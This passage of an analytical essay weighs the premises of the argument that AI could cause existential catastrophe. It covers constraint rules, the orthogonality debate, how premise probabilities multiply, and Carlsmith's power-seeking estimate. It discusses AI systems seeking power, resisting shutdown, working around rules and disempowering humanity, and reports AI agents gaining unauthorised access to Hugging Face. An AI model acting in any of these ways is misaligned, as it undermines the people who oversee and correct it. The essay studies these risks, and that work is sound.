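Muehlhauser and Helm doubt that rules would hold back a superintelligent machine. If the rules are separate from its goals, it will treat them as obstacles and look for ways around them, perhaps by building another machine without them. If the rules are part of its goals, any vague wording could lead it to act in ways nobody intended. For example, an AI that must never let people come to harm might lock them up for their safety. A short list of constraints also doesn't specify what the AI should do in situations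 the list doesn't cover.

These problems are serious for an unstoppable AI that pursues some other goal as hard as it can, but they matter less for an AI that does limited tasks under supervision. Rules such as "don't resist being switched off" and "don't use computers that nobody has given you access to" don't require a theory of the good life, and people can fix a badly worded rule when they see it fail. P6 is therefore plausible if developers have to choose a permanent goal for an unstoppable AI, but much less plausible if they only need rules that keep people in charge while they work out the rest.

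For current systems, stating the rules is easier than getting the systems to follow them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, even though anyone could have said in advance that they shouldn't. A better account of human values would not have stopped them, because their developers couldn't reliably get them to follow even a simple rule.

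## How the premises combine and which carry the most weight

Someone could find each of the six premises plausible and still doubt the conclusion. A key word might change its meaning between premises, so that they don't fit together. And even if each premise is fairly likely, it can be unlikely that all six are true.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. The first premise concerns general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities at a higher level.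 The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end.

Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument. A generally intelligent machine could do what people do, which includes reflecting on goals and sometimes giving them up, so the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might keep a foolish goal, but it is less clear why it would be dangerous. Programs already play chess and Go far better than people and threaten nobody, because they consider nothing beyond the board. To resist shutdown, Omohundro's chess robot would have to think about electricity and people too. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think about so much would never reflect on its own goal. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a Go program could work out that robbing a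 bank would pay for a bribe, but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent machine could reflect on its goal, but its only standard for comparing that goal with others is the goal itself. A machine that wants paperclips would judge a switch to nature conservation by whether it led to more paperclips. Usually it wouldn't, so the machine would keep its goal. Intelligence can also lead people to reject a claim they understand, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Likewise, the Go program could understand the claim about promises and reject it, because to this program "better" means winning more games.

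Häggström allows some exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI promises the paperclip machine a permanent heap of 10^17 paperclips if the machine adopts conservation as its goal, and threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip the AI finds if the machine refuses. The machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

His reply fails if the Kantian view is right that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and act on them. Häggström doubts that view but admits that his reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes a machine can have a stable final goal. Like Chalmers, he notes that those truths might not favour people.

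Häggström successfully defends the argument's logic, but only for machines that judge everything by one fixed goal. Neither people nor language models are obviously like that, so Müller and Cannon's objection still casts doubt on P5. A machine with abilities broad enough to satisfy P3 might be less likely to keep the goals that P5 describes.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum post, had already made a similar criticism of Bostrom's book and found a third meaning of "intelligence" in it. Bostrom's equation for an explosion treats intelligence as a single quantity that speeds up its own growth. If human intelligence is a collection of very different abilities, there may be no such quantity. Bales and colleagues add that if levels of intelligence can only be ranked, it makes no sense to say that the ability to design AI rises in proportion to them.

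The six-premise argument avoids much of this trouble by separating the ability to improve AI (P2) from the spread to other abilities (P3), but this adds one more premise that could be false.

### Multiplying probabilities

If five premises are independent and each is 70 percent likely, the chance that all five are true is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. A sixth such premise reduces it to about 12 percent. So you could think that each premise is probably true and still be fairly sure that at least one is false.

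The result changes if the premises depend on one another. Suppose there is an even chance that current training methods can take AI much further, and that each premise is 95 percent likely if they can and 45 percent likely if they can't. Every premise is still 70 percent likely overall, but the chance that all six are true is now about 37 percent. If you know only that each of the six is 70 percent likely, the chance that all are true could be anywhere from zero to 70 percent.

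Dependence between the premises can also lower their joint probability. A fast self-improvement loop would leave less time to work out what people want, so P2 makes P6 more likely. But an AI that is very good at research might also help people control its successors, which would make P5 less likely.

A catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. If an independent route to catastrophe has a 10 percent chance, the total risk rises from 12 percent to about 21 percent.

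Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* sets out Yudkowsky's case against multiplying many probabilities together in this way. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance at each stage, which made his overall chance about 2 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75 percent chance of winning the nomination.

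The probability for a late stage should assume that every earlier stage has been passed, and people find it hard to imagine how much seeing those stages passed would change their minds. They also overlook ways of skipping a stage, and they avoid extreme probabilities. If a claim is 90 percent likely and someone divides it into ten steps, each step should get a probability of about 99 percent, given the steps before it. A person who gives each step 90 percent will conclude that the claim is only 35 percent likely.

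Yudkowsky calls the method doomed and recommends never using it. That goes too far, because conditional probabilities do multiply and some outcomes do require many things to happen. His examples are a good reason to choose the figures carefully and to look for missing routes. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes a danger in adding routes, which is that overestimating the chance of each one inflates the total. Ten independent routes to disaster with a 5 percent chance each give a combined chance of about 40 percent. If the correct figure is 1 percent each, the combined chance is less than 10 percent.

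### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used this method on an argument that doesn't need an intelligence explosion. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

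| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
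| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product of the six premises' probabilities is about 5 percent. Carlsmith treats this as a lower bound, because AI could seek power and cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Trying low and high values for the premises gave him results between about 1 and 40 percent.

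To check whether the number of premises had biased the result, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. The product was again about 5 percent, though he admits he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six. Rohin Shah reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he chose his own figures without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 percent, which he later raised to about 4. This agreement doesn't test Carlsmith's choice of premises, since Shah used the same ones.

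Several critics object to that choice. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith should ask how the world might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it might avoid a catastrophe. Framed that way, safety requires many things to go right, and the estimate of risk may be higher. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* points out that a 5 percent risk implies 95 percent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter finds far too confident.

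The number of premises depends partly on how the argument is presented. Carlsmith's third premise combines much of P4 and P5, while *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats misaligned goals and power-seeking as separate claims.

Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave first, which would warn people and give them a chance to respond with product recalls, new laws and better safety standards. He thinks an intelligence explosion would make matters worse because very fast progress would leave less time for this. One of his examples of a warning is an AI gaining unauthorised access to resources, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. He gave his fourth premise a 35 percent chance of being false, partly because he thought people might respond well to such warnings. That figure now depends on how companies and governments respond to the incidents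 they have already seen.

His first two premises look much more likely in 2026 than they did in 2021, because companies are now building AI agents and using them for research. If both were certain, his other figures would give about 10 percent.

### How to find the premise that matters most

Carlsmith multiplies six probabilities, so halving any one of them halves the result, and the formula can't show which premise matters most. That depends on how much each probability could reasonably vary, and on whether the same outcome could happen another way if the premise were false.

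The table below gives illustrative probabilities for the six premises of the intelligence explosion argument, each assuming that the earlier premises are true. With every premise at its middle value, the chance that all six are true is 7.4 percent. The last column shows how this chance changes when one premise moves from its low value to its high value and the others stay at their middle values.

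| Premise | Low | Middle | High | Chance that all six are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, feasibility | 90% | 95% | 99% | 7.1% to 7.8% |
| P2, accelerating loop | 20% | 50% | 80% | 3.0% to 11.9% |
| P3, breadth | 50% | 70% | 90% | 5.3% to 9.6% |
| P4, instrumental convergence | 60% | 80% | 95% | 5.6% to 8.8% |
| P5, unsuitable goals | 10% | 40% | 90% | 1.9% to 16.8% |
| P6, no adequate target in time | 50% | 70% | 90% | 5.3% to 9.6% |

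Varying P5 across its range changes the result ninefold and varying P2 changes it fourfold, while P1 hardly affects it. P2 has a wide range because measurements put the self-improvement loop close to the point where it could sustain itself. P5 has an even wider range because the behaviour of today's models is poor evidence about the goals of a far more capable successor.

To include other routes, let x be the probability of a premise, c the chance of a catastrophe if the premise is true, and d the chance if it is false. The overall chance is

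x × c + (1 − x) × d.

A change in x therefore matters in proportion to c − d, the difference that the premise makes. If a catastrophe is nearly as likely when the premise is false as when it is true, the premise carries little weight, however uncertain it is.

With the middle values, c is about 15 percent for the accelerating loop (P2). If there is still a 10 percent chance that people lose control of AI more slowly without acceleration, moving P2 from 20 to 80 percent raises the overall chance only from 11 to 14 percent. For P5, c is about 19 percent. If AI with good goals still has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, moving P5 from 10 to 90 percent raises the overall chance from about 3 to 17 percent, so P5 still matters a great deal.

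Different ranges would change the order. Someone convinced that training almost never produces good goals might put P5 between 90 and 99 percent. For that person, the most important uncertainty would be how capable AI becomes.

### Removing one premise at a time

Even if selection effects made evolution worthless as evidence, existing AI systems would still support feasibility (P1). If P1 were false and machines never matched people at every task, Carlsmith's argument could still apply, because it requires only that AI outperform the best people at some of the tasks that confer power.

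Even without the accelerating loop (P2), humans could lose control of AI more slowly. Bales and colleagues point out that software is easy to copy, so AI systems could become very numerous and, if they cooperated, very powerful. People might also give AI power because it is useful, for example by letting it control an army's drones. Carlsmith adds that this doesn't require a single AI to take over, just as chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans even though no one person or institution rules the world.

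Slower progress would give people time to correct their mistakes, but they might not use it. Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but climate change was still getting worse when he wrote.

The argument is harder to make without breadth (P3). Carlsmith notes that an AI trying to disempower humanity might need money, computing hardware, and either human workers or automated factories, and that large projects are hard to hide. If its self-improvement never extended to any ability that confers power, it couldn't take over, whatever its goals.

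If instrumental convergence (P4) were false, AI systems with different goals wouldn't generally seek power. But someone might still deliberately give an AI a power-seeking goal, as Bales and colleagues note, and a government or company could use an obedient AI to take control of a country. Carlsmith leaves these cases out of his estimate. Such cases could be catastrophic, but they depend on who controls the AI, so they don't support the claim that an explosion would be disastrous by default.

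If AI systems had good goals, P5 would be false and an intelligence explosion need not be a catastrophe. An AI that cared about people would presumably refuse to help a tyrant, whereas an obedient AI would help. The remaining dangers would be honest mistakes and other AI systems with worse goals. Removing P5 therefore rules out more ways for disaster to happen than removing P2 or P4.

An adequate statement of human values would make P6 false, but it would help much less by itself, since developers would still have to get an AI to adopt those values. If training reliably gave AI good goals anyway, nobody would need the statement. P6 therefore matters most if developers learn to choose an AI's goals before they know which goals to choose.

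### Which premise different authors treat as central

Some critics treat the accelerating loop as decisive. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, an early forum post, relies partly on the argument from diminishing returns. It also argues that, without advanced nanotechnology, an AI would need ordinary factories and human help, which it could hardly obtain unnoticed. The post further cites the lack of any program that had taught itself chess from the rules alone, which AlphaZero has since done. The point about factories is still a good argument against a sudden takeover, but a much weaker one against a slow loss of control, in which people might build the factories and hand them over to AI.

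Thorstad argues against both the accelerating loop and the use of the power-seeking theorems. Both criticisms matter to his case because Carlsmith's slower routes would remain even if Thorstad were right about the loop. But the two criticisms together don't settle P5, because training might still produce AI with dangerous goals even if he is right about the theorems.

Bales and colleagues treat power-seeking as the main problem and an explosion as one of several reasons to expect AI capable of succeeding at it. They note that an explosion could cause power-seeking, if people start one and end up with a misaligned AI, or result from it, if a misaligned AI starts one because greater ability would help it reach its goals. They regard both arguments as unsettled and want more attention to the goals future systems are likely to have, the subject of P5.

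Yudkowsky's emphasis has changed. The intelligence explosion came first in his 2013 list of theses, but *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Soares, argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, everyone will die. This conditional claim doesn't depend on how quickly AI becomes superintelligent. It depends mainly on P5, since Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't choose what a trained system will want, and on their view that people would lose a conflict with such a system. Carlsmith reports that several writers have noticed a shift in the arguments for AI risk over the years. He sees some shift too, but thinks the central worry is still that very capable agents with bad goals would have reasons to disempower people.

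Chan and colleagues, by contrast, focus on the accelerating loop. That focus suits a paper for policymakers, even if P5 matters more to whether an explosion ends badly. A government can monitor and limit the pace of progress, but nobody yet has a reliable way to inspect an AI's final goals. Limiting the pace would also give researchers more time to find one.
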